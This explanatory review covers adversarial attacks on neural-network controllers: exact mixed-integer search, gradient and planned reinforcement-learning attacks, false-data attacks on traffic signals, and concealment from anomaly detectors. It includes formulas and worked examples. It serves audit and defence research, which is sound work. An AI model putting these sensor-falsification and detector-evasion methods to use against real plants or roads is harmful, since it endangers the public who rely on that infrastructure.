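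Kashyap and colleagues hypothesize that the pancreas was easier to attack than the aircraft systems because small changes are diluted across the six layers of ACAS Xu and hidden by a normalization step that rescales the inputs before the first layer. The evidence for this is thin. Attacks on the pancreas took less time to solve for, but single-input attacks on it succeeded about 2 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for HCAS and 10 per cent for ACAS Xu. The attack goals differed too much for those rates to show which system is more robust. The three networks also differ in the number of inputs, the kind of output and the training data, and no experiment varied the depth or the normalization alone.

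Depth alone does not shrink a change to the input, because a layer with large weights enlarges it. The heater's first neuron, for example, doubles a change in $x_1$. Normalization may matter mainly because of how the experiments capped the perturbation. The aircraft tests used the same cap of 5 for distances, angles and speeds. A shift of 5 feet in the distance to another aircraft is negligible, whereas 5 radians is most of a full circle. A network can therefore look robust or fragile under such a cap depending on the units of the inputs the attacker can change.

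### When no solution exists

If a mixed-integer program has no solution, no false input within the stated limits can produce the stated output. This is the most useful property of exact search for a defender, because when an ordinary test finds no attack, a cleverer attacker might still find one.

In the heater example, suppose that damage begins at $y = 1.5$ and that alarms hold both readings within 0.1 of their true values of 1. The total for $h_1$ then lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so $h_1$ is always on. The total for $h_2$ lies between −0.7 and −0.3, so $h_2$ is always off. The output is therefore always $2x_1 - x_2$, and an attacker can raise it to at most $2.2 - 0.9 = 1.3$, which is too low to cause damage. If the engineer loosens the alarm on $x_2$ to 0.3, the earlier attack becomes possible again, so that alarm must be tighter than 0.3.

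An audit of a real controller would follow the same steps. The operator takes recorded readings, sets the limits from the alarm thresholds in use, and names a harmful action. The solver either proves the action unreachable or returns an attack, and the readings altered in that attack are the ones that most need protection. In one of the pancreas tests, for example, 13 pairs of inputs out of 2,701 could push the output from 204 to between 210 and 215. If the same few inputs kept turning up in these attacks, the operator would know which channels to secure first. Kashyap and colleagues suggest a related use, searching a trained network for unexpected outputs that its training didn't cover.

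Power engineers had the same idea early on. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) applied the mixed-integer encoding to networks for power systems. It set out programs to prove that no small change to an input alters the network's classification, and to find the largest region around an input in which the classification stays the same. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) modelled a stealthy attacker on a grid's control system as a mixed-integer program, with the alarm's limits on how much each monitored channel may change per cycle as constraints. Such programs scale poorly for large grids, so the design keeps the number of switches down. An audit that models the plant along with the controller can hit size limits even when the neural network is small.

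A certificate applies to only one starting point. With the heater at $x = (1.2, 1)$, the output is already 1.4, and an attacker can raise it to 1.5 by adding only 0.05 to $x_1$, which is well within the alarm's limit. The auditor has to repeat the calculation for many recorded situations or let the true readings vary over a range as well, which makes the problem harder. The certificate also covers only one time step, and several permitted changes in a row may add up to a change that the alarm would have caught in a single step.

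The operator is usually better placed than an attacker to compute the smallest false input, because it already has the alarm settings, the records and often the network's weights. A vendor who keeps the weights secret may hinder an attacker, but also prevents the operator from running its own audit.

### How large a network exact search can handle

In 2018, exact search was still very slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives the example of a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, where a leading method of the time could take a few hours to check a single data point. ACAS Xu networks are this size.

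The ACAS Xu networks have since become an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that decide whether a network can ever break a given rule. The organizers posed 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three of the thirteen tools answered all of them, mostly within a few seconds. These questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas ReLUSyn searches for the best attack. But as Tjeng and colleagues point out, a tool that gives reliable yes-or-no answers can also find the smallest harmful change, by repeating the question with a larger or smaller allowed change.

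The leading tools now use graphics processors to calculate bounds on the neurons' outputs and combine this with branch and bound, rather than relying mainly on general-purpose solvers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks. It settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 80 per cent of the questions in a set that excluded those a simple method could answer. It settled 63 per cent of the questions in a set chosen for difficulty.

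The contest also included networks for tasks closer to control. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions about networks that predict how to run a power grid, the largest of which had 680,000 parameters. It also settled all 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and all 60 about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The insulin network in ReLUSyn has a few thousand parameters at most. For controllers of that size, it would be unwise to assume the calculation is too slow for an attacker who has the weights and can see the readings.

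Building such tools may also require less skill than it used to. A small team at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, while the winner solved 3,164.

An auditor needs correct answers as well as fast ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while another tool gave 955, which its author attributed partly to a late programming error. An operator who wants to rely on a proof that no attack exists would be safer getting it from two independent tools.

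The network in a proof also differs from the one running the plant, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and real computers round. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ and then subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory and badly on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to catch them. An insider who trains the controller and knows which computer it will run on might build such a network, which an outsider who sends false readings could not do. The audit would then certify a network that behaves differently in the plant.

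## The view that knowledge of the network is the danger: gradients and attacks planned over time

An attacker who has the weights and doesn't need a guaranteed best answer can use a much faster method than exact search. The attacker calculates the gradient, which lists how the output would respond to a slight rise in each input, and then pushes every input in the harmful direction.

### From weights to a direction

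When both readings of the invented heater controller are at 1, its power is $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, so the gradient is $(2, -1)$. A small rise in $x_1$ raises the power by twice that rise, and a small rise in $x_2$ lowers the power by the same amount as the rise. If the alarms allow each reading to move by 0.1, an attacker following the gradient would raise $x_1$ and lower $x_2$ by that much. This increases the power from 1 to 1.3, the same maximum that the exact calculation gave.

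The general rule is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Here $J$ is whatever the attacker wants to increase, $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget for each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, as +1 or −1. The attack moves every input by its full budget because it treats $J$ as linear, so a smaller move would increase $J$ by less. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

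The rule is exact only if the network stays linear for every change within the budget. Suppose the heater's readings are $x = (0.2, 0.6)$. Both neurons are off, so the power and every slope are 0, and the rule gives no change. Yet with a budget of 0.2 the attacker could report $(0.4, 0.4)$, which switches the first neuron on and raises the power to 0.4.

A more careful version takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

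$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k))\right).$$

The search starts at the true readings, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any reading outside the permitted range back to its nearest edge. This method is projected gradient descent, which *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) traces to earlier work on fooling image classifiers. Its small steps can follow bends that a single large step would jump over. It still can't leave the heater's flat spot unless the attacker starts the search somewhere else, and unlike exact search, it can't show that no attack exists.

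### The first attacks on learned policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use the one-step rule to attack trained policies. Later attacks have surpassed theirs, so the work is now mainly of historical interest. They attacked networks that played four Atari games. Each network received the last four frames of the game, at 84 × 84 pixels, and chose a move. The attack treated the network's highest-rated move as the right one and changed the pixels in whatever direction made that move less likely.

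Huang and colleagues tested three training methods, one of which produces networks that take the move with the highest score. A tiny change in the input usually doesn't change which move is chosen, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted the scores to probabilities, which change smoothly, and followed the gradient of those. The same approach would work on a controller that can only switch a pump on or off, provided it calculates scores first.

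With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. Such small changes were enough partly because the four input frames contain 28,224 pixel values, and the rule pushes all of them in directions whose effects add up. The insulin controller has 74 inputs and ACAS Xu has five, so attacking either would probably require larger changes to each input.

A change of 0.001 is also about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. An attacker could not make it by painting a sign, or even by altering the saved image file, because rounding would erase it. They would have to change the values after the software had converted the image to more precise numbers, which takes an insider's access.

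Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels, which did the most damage. In the table-tennis game Pong, the most effective such change added a fake ball below the real one. This result is more relevant to an insider who can reach only two or three sensors. The attack was weaker when the attackers had to calculate the gradient on a different network trained for the same game, and weaker still if that network was trained by a different method. It remained harmful in most games.

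### Why one wrong action is seldom enough

A controller acts repeatedly, so its next action may undo the harm from one false reading. Suppose the toy water tank holds 2.00 metres of water and overflows at 2.50. One false low reading makes the controller run the pump at full speed for a minute, which raises the level to 2.05. The next true reading is high, so the controller slows the pump. To flood the site, the attacker has to keep the pump at full speed for ten minutes, with false readings that get further from the true level as the tank fills.

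*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound along the trajectory in control, unlike in the classification of separate images. An attacker therefore has to consider what state each false reading will leave the plant in, as well as what the controller will do next.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, wrote this down as a decision problem for the attacker. Each time step has five parts:

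1. The plant is in a true state $s_t$, which the attacker can see.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\bar s_t$ no further than $\varepsilon$ from the true one.
3. The controller acts on the false state, choosing $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid \bar s_t)$.
4. The plant responds from its true state, moving to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.
5. The attacker collects a reward, for instance $-r(s_t, a_t)$, where $r$ is the controller's own measure of success.

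The attacker tries to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. An attacker who wants to waste energy can set the reward to the energy each action consumes, and one who wants the plant to oscillate can reward swings.

Steps 3 and 4 combine into a single formula for how the plant responds to a false reading:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s, \bar s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

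The attacker can treat the controller as part of the environment, so planning an attack becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model for choosing actions step by step. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the best solution to this process is also the best possible attack on a fixed policy. An attacker who knows the policy, the plant and the rewards can compute that solution, at least for small problems. An attacker without this knowledge can approach it by trial and error, using the same reinforcement learning methods that engineers use to train controllers.

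Attacks that work without knowledge of the network weaken the case for treating its weights as the main danger. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers that did not use the victim's gradients. They also gave an example with no neural network, in which an agent moves from square to square across a grid towards a goal. The agent used an exact lookup table and reached its goal easily when it was not attacked. An attacker who could shift its reported position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap, because the agent was looking up the wrong square in a correct table.

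### Planned attacks compared with gradient attacks

Russo and Proutiere trained attackers on four simulated control tasks and compared them with a gradient attack that treated each step separately. The table gives the average performance loss with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, measured on the policy that each attacker was trained against.

| Task | Gradient attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
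| Balance a pole on a cart | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Drive a car out of a valley, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Land a spacecraft | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The gradient attack makes a bad action more likely now, but its measure of "bad" assumes the controller will act normally from then on. The planned attack accounts for the false readings still to come. The attacker may therefore prefer a mildly wrong action to a severely wrong one if it leads to a state where the next false reading can do serious harm.

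Another test on the discrete car task separates the effect of planning from that of knowing the policy. Undisturbed, the car took an average of 103 steps to get out of the valley. The gradient attack, which uses the policy but doesn't plan, raised this to 135. An attacker that planned without access to the policy's internals raised it to 163, and one that also used the policy's gradient to guide its training raised it to 174. Planning delayed the car more than knowledge of the policy did, although Russo and Proutiere warn that the gain from the gradient depended heavily on their settings.

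However, the planner had practised against the same policy it attacked, which gave it a kind of knowledge of the network even though the weights stayed hidden. Russo and Proutiere conclude that their attacks carry over well to other policies for the same task. This is right for the pole, but on the discrete car task the average loss over three policies was only 28.5 per cent.

A recent experiment shows how misleading a gradient attack can be as a test. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained an agent to cross a small map to a pot of gold while avoiding bombs. The attacker could shift each coordinate of the agent's reported position by up to half a step. A ten-step gradient attack could change the agent's preferred move in 28 per cent of the places it visited, but the average score fell only from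 4.08 to 4.06. A trained attacker lowered the average score to −18.12.

The lowest score, −20.75, came from a search that used the victim's own network. At each step, the search tried 32 false positions, worked out which move each would produce, and checked how highly the network rated that move at the true position. Those ratings already estimate a move's long-term consequences, so the attacker got much of the benefit of planning without having to plan. Given the spread between runs, the search and the trained attacker scored too closely to show that the search is better. The results still show that the network's weights are more useful to an attacker who uses them to estimate harm than to one who only tries to change the next action.

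The attacks can differ in the kind of effect they have as well as its size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on simulated walking robots, a strong earlier attack made the robots stop moving, while the trained attacker made them move backwards.

### Attacks correlated over time

A planner like Russo and Proutiere's works from the present state alone. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that also uses the recent history of states, actions and its own false inputs. It processes this history over three windows of different lengths with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It learned from 40,000 recorded attacks of other kinds, and favoured the false inputs that had done more harm than usual in similar situations. He, Yu and colleagues tested it on six Atari games, simulated robots and a football simulator.

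In the black-box tests, the attacker had only substitute networks and an undisturbed copy of the game. The scores below are the victims', so a lower score means a more harmful attack, and each range covers victims trained by four methods. PA-AD is an earlier planned attack that also uses reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box |
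|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 to 427 | 356 to 427 | 20 to 21 | 20 to 21 |
| One-step gradient rule | 34 to 41 | 118 to 130 | −20 | 18 to 20 |
| PA-AD | 46 to 66 | 98 to 124 | −21 to −10 | −16 to −9 |
| He and colleagues | 6 to 8 | 20 to 28 | −21 to −20 | −19 to −16 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. When the attacker had the weights, the plain gradient rule made the victims lose almost every point, so planning could add little. Without the weights, the gradient rule was nearly harmless, while the attacker with a memory still won most points. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have stopped the simple attack on Pong but hardly affected the sophisticated one. Planned attacks don't always do better, since PA-AD did worse than the gradient rule in white-box Breakout, though a rival's tuning may have put PA-AD at a disadvantage.

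The black-box averages for Qbert are identical to the white-box ones, and nearly all of those for Seaquest and Space Invaders are too. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command as the only Atari games where the two kinds of attack can be meaningfully compared. In Chopper Command, the new attack cut scores from over 3,500 to about 410 or 420 when the attacker had the network's weights, and to between 570 and 640 when the attacker did not.

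The attacker also needed good examples to learn from. When He and colleagues trained it only on records of random tampering, one victim's Seaquest score barely fell, from 2,385 to 2,326, although its counterpart in Qbert still lost more than two thirds of its points. Once trained, the attacker took about two milliseconds to produce a false input, so unlike ReLUSyn, it would be fast enough to keep up with an aircraft.

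### Knowing the system but only the odds

Many real systems contain several networks, and ordinary software decides which one matters at a given moment. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model an attacker who understands that software but has only a rough idea of the networks. The software is a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. Their simplified car has six modes: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking.

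In mode $s$, the attacker tries to force an action $a^\dagger$ and succeeds with a known probability $\alpha_{s,a^\dagger}$. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. Let $p(s' \mid s)$ be the chance that an undisturbed car in mode $s$ goes to mode $s'$ next, added up over all the actions that lead there. With $\alpha$ short for $\alpha_{s,a^\dagger}$, the chance under attack is

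$$q(s' \mid s, a^\dagger) = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p(s' \mid s) & \text{if } a^\dagger \text{ leads to } s', \\ (1-\alpha)\,p(s' \mid s) & \text{if it leads elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the attacker has a 0.3 chance of making a lane-keeping car brake, and the car would brake without the attack in a tenth of steps. The total chance of braking is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target mode, discounted for delay. Solving this decision problem gives the best action to attempt in each mode.

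Choi and colleagues take an attacker who wants the car to stop. From lane keeping, there are routes through decelerating and through parking. Say the attacker can reach either mode equally easily, has a 0.6 chance per step of turning braking into a stop, and has only a 0.2 chance from parking. If a failed attempt leaves the car in the same mode, the stop takes under two steps on average from braking and five from parking, so the attacker should make the car brake. Now suppose engineers protect the engine data that the car uses while braking, and the 0.6 falls to 0.1. The attacker's best move during lane keeping switches to parking, although nobody has touched the networks or sensors used for lane keeping. (Choi and colleagues write that the attacker prefers the route with the smaller $\alpha$, but their own formula implies the larger.)

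An attack's success also depends on how the car normally behaves. A fake obstacle works well against a car that tends to brake for hazards, but a car tuned to keep moving would drive round it, so the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

The work is at an early stage and reports no attack on a real or simulated vehicle. It treats the odds of success as fixed for each mode, regardless of what the camera sees, and leaves out attacks that misfire and produce an unintended third action. The attacker also has to estimate these odds, which is easier for an insider with the test records than for an outsider. Even so, the example shows that testing each network separately can miss the attacker's best route.

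### Network, plant and logic as separate assets

An attacker may know the network, the plant or the surrounding logic without knowing the other two. The network and the plant affect the attack's gradient through separate factors. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, calculate this gradient as a product of three factors: how the false input changes the action, how the action changes the plant, and how harmful that change is.

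In the toy tank, a controller might slow the pump by 2 units for each metre the reported level rises. Each unit of pump speed adds 0.10 metres a minute to the real level, and a higher level brings the tank closer to overflowing. Multiplying $-2$ by $0.10$ gives $-0.2$, so the attacker should report a lower level. Someone who had only the weights would know the $-2$ and could change the pump speed at will, but could not tell whether a faster pump was dangerous, since in a tank that feeds a fire hydrant the danger might instead be a slow pump.

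Fan and colleagues tested how much each kind of knowledge helped an attacker, using a small robot driving round an indoor track. They tampered with the numbers that its camera software passed to the controller. One attack used models of the robot's motion and of unsafe behaviour, both learned from recordings. The other only tried to make the controller's action as different as possible from the correct one. With access to the controller's gradients, each attack drove the robot off the track in five of five runs. When the attacker had only a surrogate for the network, the attack that used the learned models succeeded in 17 of 19 runs, and the other in 4 of 10. Random changes of the same size never succeeded. The runs were few and used a single robot, but they suggest that knowledge of the plant can make up for much of what the attacker doesn't know about the network.

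An insider may have only one of these assets. For example, the person who programmed the changeovers between operating modes knows when the learned controller is in control and when a simpler rule overrides it. That can determine whether a false reading has any effect. This person still has that knowledge if the weights file is locked away, and colleagues can combine what they each know.

### Alarms, operators and practice runs

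Most of these experiments set a perturbation budget but include no alarm, and a perturbation's size is a poor guide to whether a detector would catch it. In the toy tank, an attacker with a budget of 0.10 metres might report a level 0.10 too low one minute and 0.10 too high the next. Both readings are within the budget, but they make the level seem to jump by 0.20, which exceeds the residual detector's threshold of 0.03. The readings an attacker can report without raising the alarm depend on the last false reading, so a planner would have to include that reading in the state. By contrast, *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes how an attacker can design large changes that remain statistically undetectable.

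He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 of their false inputs per game. In Pong the detectors caught 45 and 35 per cent, which the researchers present as evidence of stealth. That holds for a single game frame, but a controller receives a stream of inputs. If a detector caught 35 per cent of the false inputs independently, the chance of ten in a row getting through would be about 1 per cent. Whether a plant could use such a detector depends on its false alarm rate, which can't be worked out from the detection rates alone.

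Adding alarms would not reveal every attack. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies learned control of mobile phone networks, where an attacker can create real traffic that the system then reports truthfully. Below a certain threshold, honest and manipulated cases produce identical observations, so no detector can tell them apart, however much data its designers have.

Trained attackers also need practice. Venkatesh and colleagues trained theirs for 40,000 steps, with no limit on failures. At one step a minute, that would take four weeks of continuous tampering with a working water tank. An insider would therefore need a good simulator, which some plants keep for training staff, or enough recorded data to build one.

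None of the simulated victims has an operator who might get suspicious and switch to manual control. It is unclear how much an operator would help, since the staff at Maroochy took weeks to recognise an attack that was causing obvious faults. Some attacks would be harder to notice than that one. In a driving simulator, Fan and colleagues raised the time a car spent speeding from almost nothing to about 12 steps per trip, while its overall driving score fell only from 257 to 247.

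## The view that access to the inputs is the danger

The opposing view is that an attacker who can write to a controller's inputs can do most of the possible harm without knowing the network. A controller's purpose largely determines how it responds to its measurements. A heater gives more power to a colder room, and a traffic signal gives more green time to a longer queue, so anyone who knows what the controller is for knows in which direction to falsify the measurements. ReLUSyn finds the smallest harmful change, but an insider who types numbers into the pipeline may not need to keep the change that small.

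### A traffic signal in Cologne

The best evidence for this view is the October 2026 traffic-signal study by Saleh and colleagues. They simulated a real junction in Cologne with four roads leading into it, each with two signal-controlled lanes. Every ten seconds, the learned controller receives the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of the eight lanes, 16 numbers in all, and picks one of eight safe combinations of green lights. The controller performed well without an attack, with an average wait of 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for a fixed timetable on the same traffic.

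The attacker controls the reports from one of the four approaches, and can see only that approach's four numbers and which lights are green. The attacker can raise the two queue lengths, but can't lower them or change the waiting times. A "ten-vehicle budget" means ten invented cars on each of the two lanes, or twenty altogether.

Saleh and colleagues compared several attackers under these limits. One always reported the maximum, and another added random numbers of cars. A better-informed attacker watched the junction, trained a surrogate to predict the controller's choices, and used the surrogate's gradient to find reports that would change those choices. This surrogate predicted 79 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 99 per cent for a surrogate with access to all 16 inputs. The table gives the average wait in seconds over eight random variations (seeds) of the same traffic.

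| Attacker | Information about the controller | Ten cars per lane | Twenty cars per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | None | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate | Its choices and four of its inputs | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Better surrogate | Its choices and all its inputs | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | None | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The attacker who always reported the maximum did at least as much harm as the attackers who used surrogates. It did more harm than they did at ten cars, but that difference is uncertain because its results varied by about two seconds between seeds. Attackers with the better surrogate did only slightly more harm than those with the poor one.

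A separate comparison over ten seeds included a white-box attacker, which had the controller's actual weights. At ten cars per lane, the average wait was 16.4 seconds under the surrogate attack and 17.0 under the white-box attack, a difference within the noise. When Saleh and colleagues let the white-box attacker change all 16 inputs in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds. They treat this unrestricted attack as an upper bound and call the restricted attacks realizable, meaning that a roadside attacker could carry them out.

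The delay fell almost entirely on other drivers. In the surrogate attack with ten cars per lane, the attacker's approach had a green light 66 per cent of the time, up from 46 per cent. The average wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. An attacker could therefore have an ordinary selfish motive, such as getting a fleet of delivery vans through the junction faster.

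### Why there was nothing to learn

The gradient rule shows what an attacker gains from the weights. Suppose the attacker wants to raise some quantity $J$, such as the preference for green on one approach, by adding $\delta_i$ to each writable input $i$. For small changes,

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i w_i \delta_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the slope of $J$ with respect to that input. If each input can move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$, the greatest gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. To get it, the attacker has to know the sign of every slope. Someone who picks the signs by tossing a coin gains nothing on average, and typically ends up about $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ above or below zero.

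With $n$ inputs of equal slope, the informed attacker's gain is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical size of the guesser's result. The factor is 4 for the junction, which has 16 inputs, and about 11 for the robot that Fan and colleagues attacked, which has 130. This helps explain why random changes never drove that robot off its track.

At the Cologne junction, the attacker can only add cars, so each $\delta_i$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. If a longer reported queue never makes the controller less likely to serve that approach, no slope is negative, and the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ for both lanes. An attacker can make this choice without the weights by entering the largest number allowed.

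Random inflation also seems to be weak more because it adds fewer cars than because the attacker lacks knowledge. If it draws evenly between zero and the cap, it adds half the cap on average, or about ten cars per lane with a cap of twenty. At that cap it produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding ten.

Saleh and colleagues describe the attacker who always reports the maximum as having zero knowledge. The attacker knows nothing about the network but does know, like most drivers, that signals favour long queues. In a chemical plant with dozens of interacting valves, it might be much less obvious which way to falsify the readings to cause harm. An insider could know this from experience, whereas a stranger with the same write access might have to guess.

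### Vehicles that learn to lie

Earlier traffic research also suggested that access to the inputs is the danger. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studied I-SIG, a conventional signal controller that plans its green times from messages that vehicles broadcast. The simulated attacker built a surrogate of I-SIG from public broadcasts alone. When the surrogate ran the junction in place of I-SIG, total delay rose by only 1.5 per cent, which showed how accurate it was. The attacker then sent false messages with valid certificates. One false vehicle per planning round raised total delay by 19 per cent, and up to ten raised it by 23 per cent.

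That single false vehicle appeared to approach slowly, which changed the expected arrival time of the last car, one of the two quantities that most affected the surrogate's predictions. Knowing the controller's logic may therefore have helped the attacker, but the study did not include an attacker without that knowledge for comparison.

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) made such a comparison in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*. They simulated 493 vehicles on a Monaco street network with 30 signalled junctions under learned control. Thirty of the vehicles colluded to shorten their own journeys. Each could claim to be zero to ten vehicles, and none could see the signals' policies. The colluders learned what to claim by trial and error over about 3,000 simulated runs.

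When the 30 vehicles were honest, they waited 15.3 seconds on average. Random claims cut this to 3.1 seconds, always claiming the maximum of ten vehicles cut it to about 2.0, and the learned lies cut it to about 1.2. The simple rule of always claiming the maximum therefore achieved 94 per cent of the learned strategy's saving. Qu and colleagues report that learning cut the wait by a further 41 per cent, but that was only 0.8 seconds. They also estimate that 1,000 training runs could take at least a year on real roads.

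Learning probably helped because the colluders interfered with one another. If two colluders on crossing roads each claim to be ten vehicles, their claims cancel out, and one would do better to give way. Qu and colleagues therefore let nearby colluders exchange messages. Coordinating in this way requires knowledge of the other attackers and the traffic more than of the signal's network.

In both traffic studies of learned controllers, the attacker may need several credentials to pose as several vehicles. Saleh and colleagues say they don't claim that one authenticated vehicle can appear as ten. The attacker might need one compromised roadside unit or twenty stolen identities, depending on how the junction collects reports. How many credentials the attacker can get and how fast the operator can revoke them may limit this attack more than keeping the network secret does.

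### How far the Cologne result reaches

The study covers one junction, and most of its detailed results come from one unusually vulnerable controller. Saleh and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack on five newly trained controllers, and the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The worst of the five reached 13.3 seconds, still below the 15.4 in the main experiment. They nevertheless write in their limitations that every result uses a single trained controller. They don't report how the simple maximum rule performed on the new controllers. The surrogate attack still worked when they raised or lowered the traffic by 20 per cent.

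The experiment also had no detector. An attacker who always adds ten cars per lane reports a queue of at least ten even after a long green light. A basic plausibility check might flag this, and the attacker would then have to choose when to falsify the counts and by how much. The surrogate already falsified the counts less often, on 77 per cent of decisions. Saleh and colleagues also tried a rule that attacks only at moments it classifies as critical. It acted on 4 per cent of decisions and caused no measurable delay, but they say its threshold would need retuning for this controller.

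Somebody should also notice the delay, because the average wait almost tripled and the other three approaches were still sending accurate reports of their growing queues. If the operator responded by switching to the fixed timetable, however, the wait would rise to 38.9 seconds, which is longer than under the attacked controller even with twenty invented cars per lane. A fallback controller at this junction would have to be better than the timetable to be worth using against the restricted attacks.

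The comparison may also understate how much the weights help an attacker. The white-box attacker followed the gradient one decision at a time, and in several of Russo and Proutiere's tests that method did far less harm than planned attacks. An attacker with the weights could plan a sequence of false queues, or copy the maximum rule whenever that worked better. The 17.0-second figure shows only that one way of using the weights added little on these two channels.

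### When every input is writable

The increase from 17.0 to 56.4 seconds suggests that knowing the controller's weights may help an insider who can both raise and lower many inputs. But the unrestricted attacker could change 14 more inputs and could also lower values, and there was no uninformed attacker with the same freedom to compare it with. Without knowing the weights, such an attacker could report empty roads where cars were waiting and long queues where there were none, which might account for much of the 56.4 seconds.

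Fan and colleagues come closer to measuring how much knowledge helps an attacker who has broad access. In their simulations, the attacker could raise or lower every input. The table gives the average number of steps, in runs of up to 300, on which a vehicle broke a safety rule by leaving a permitted area or, in the corridor tasks, by speeding. The last two columns show results for the same attack method, first with the attacker's own surrogate and then with the victim's real gradients.

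| Task | No attack | Random changes | Surrogate | Victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car in a corridor | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone in a corridor | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

The value of the victim's gradients varied greatly. They added about 4 per cent to the harm for the circling car, but quadrupled it for the drone in a corridor. The same drone broke more rules under random changes than under the surrogate attack, so a bad surrogate can be worse than none. (The surrogate figures are averages over 50 runs and the others over 20, which makes small differences unreliable.)

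Results on the physical robot were also mixed. Fan and colleagues scored each run by the share of steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit, or which it missed because it had left the track. Without the victim's gradients, the attack that used learned models of motion and safety scored 65 per cent instead of 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack that only tried to change the robot's actions fell from 84 to 35 per cent. The contrast again suggests that knowledge of the plant can substitute for knowledge of the weights.

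An attacker can train the learned models on recordings of a different controller doing the same task. In the simulations, these recordings worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack, with a median of 1.03 times the harm. An attacker may therefore need only write access and records from a similar machine.

### The experiment that would decide it

When an alarm monitors the inputs, an attacker's knowledge of the alarm can matter more than access to the inputs. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who try to hide a disturbance in a water system from a neural network alarm. In one 82-variable system, the alarm flagged 68 per cent of the attacked moments when nobody tried to hide them. When the attacker could rewrite every sensor, this fell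 to 7 per cent, both for a plain replay of earlier readings and for a white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the network. When the attacker could rewrite only the sensors connected to one site computer, the alarm still flagged 64 per cent under the replay but only 12 per cent under the white-box attack.

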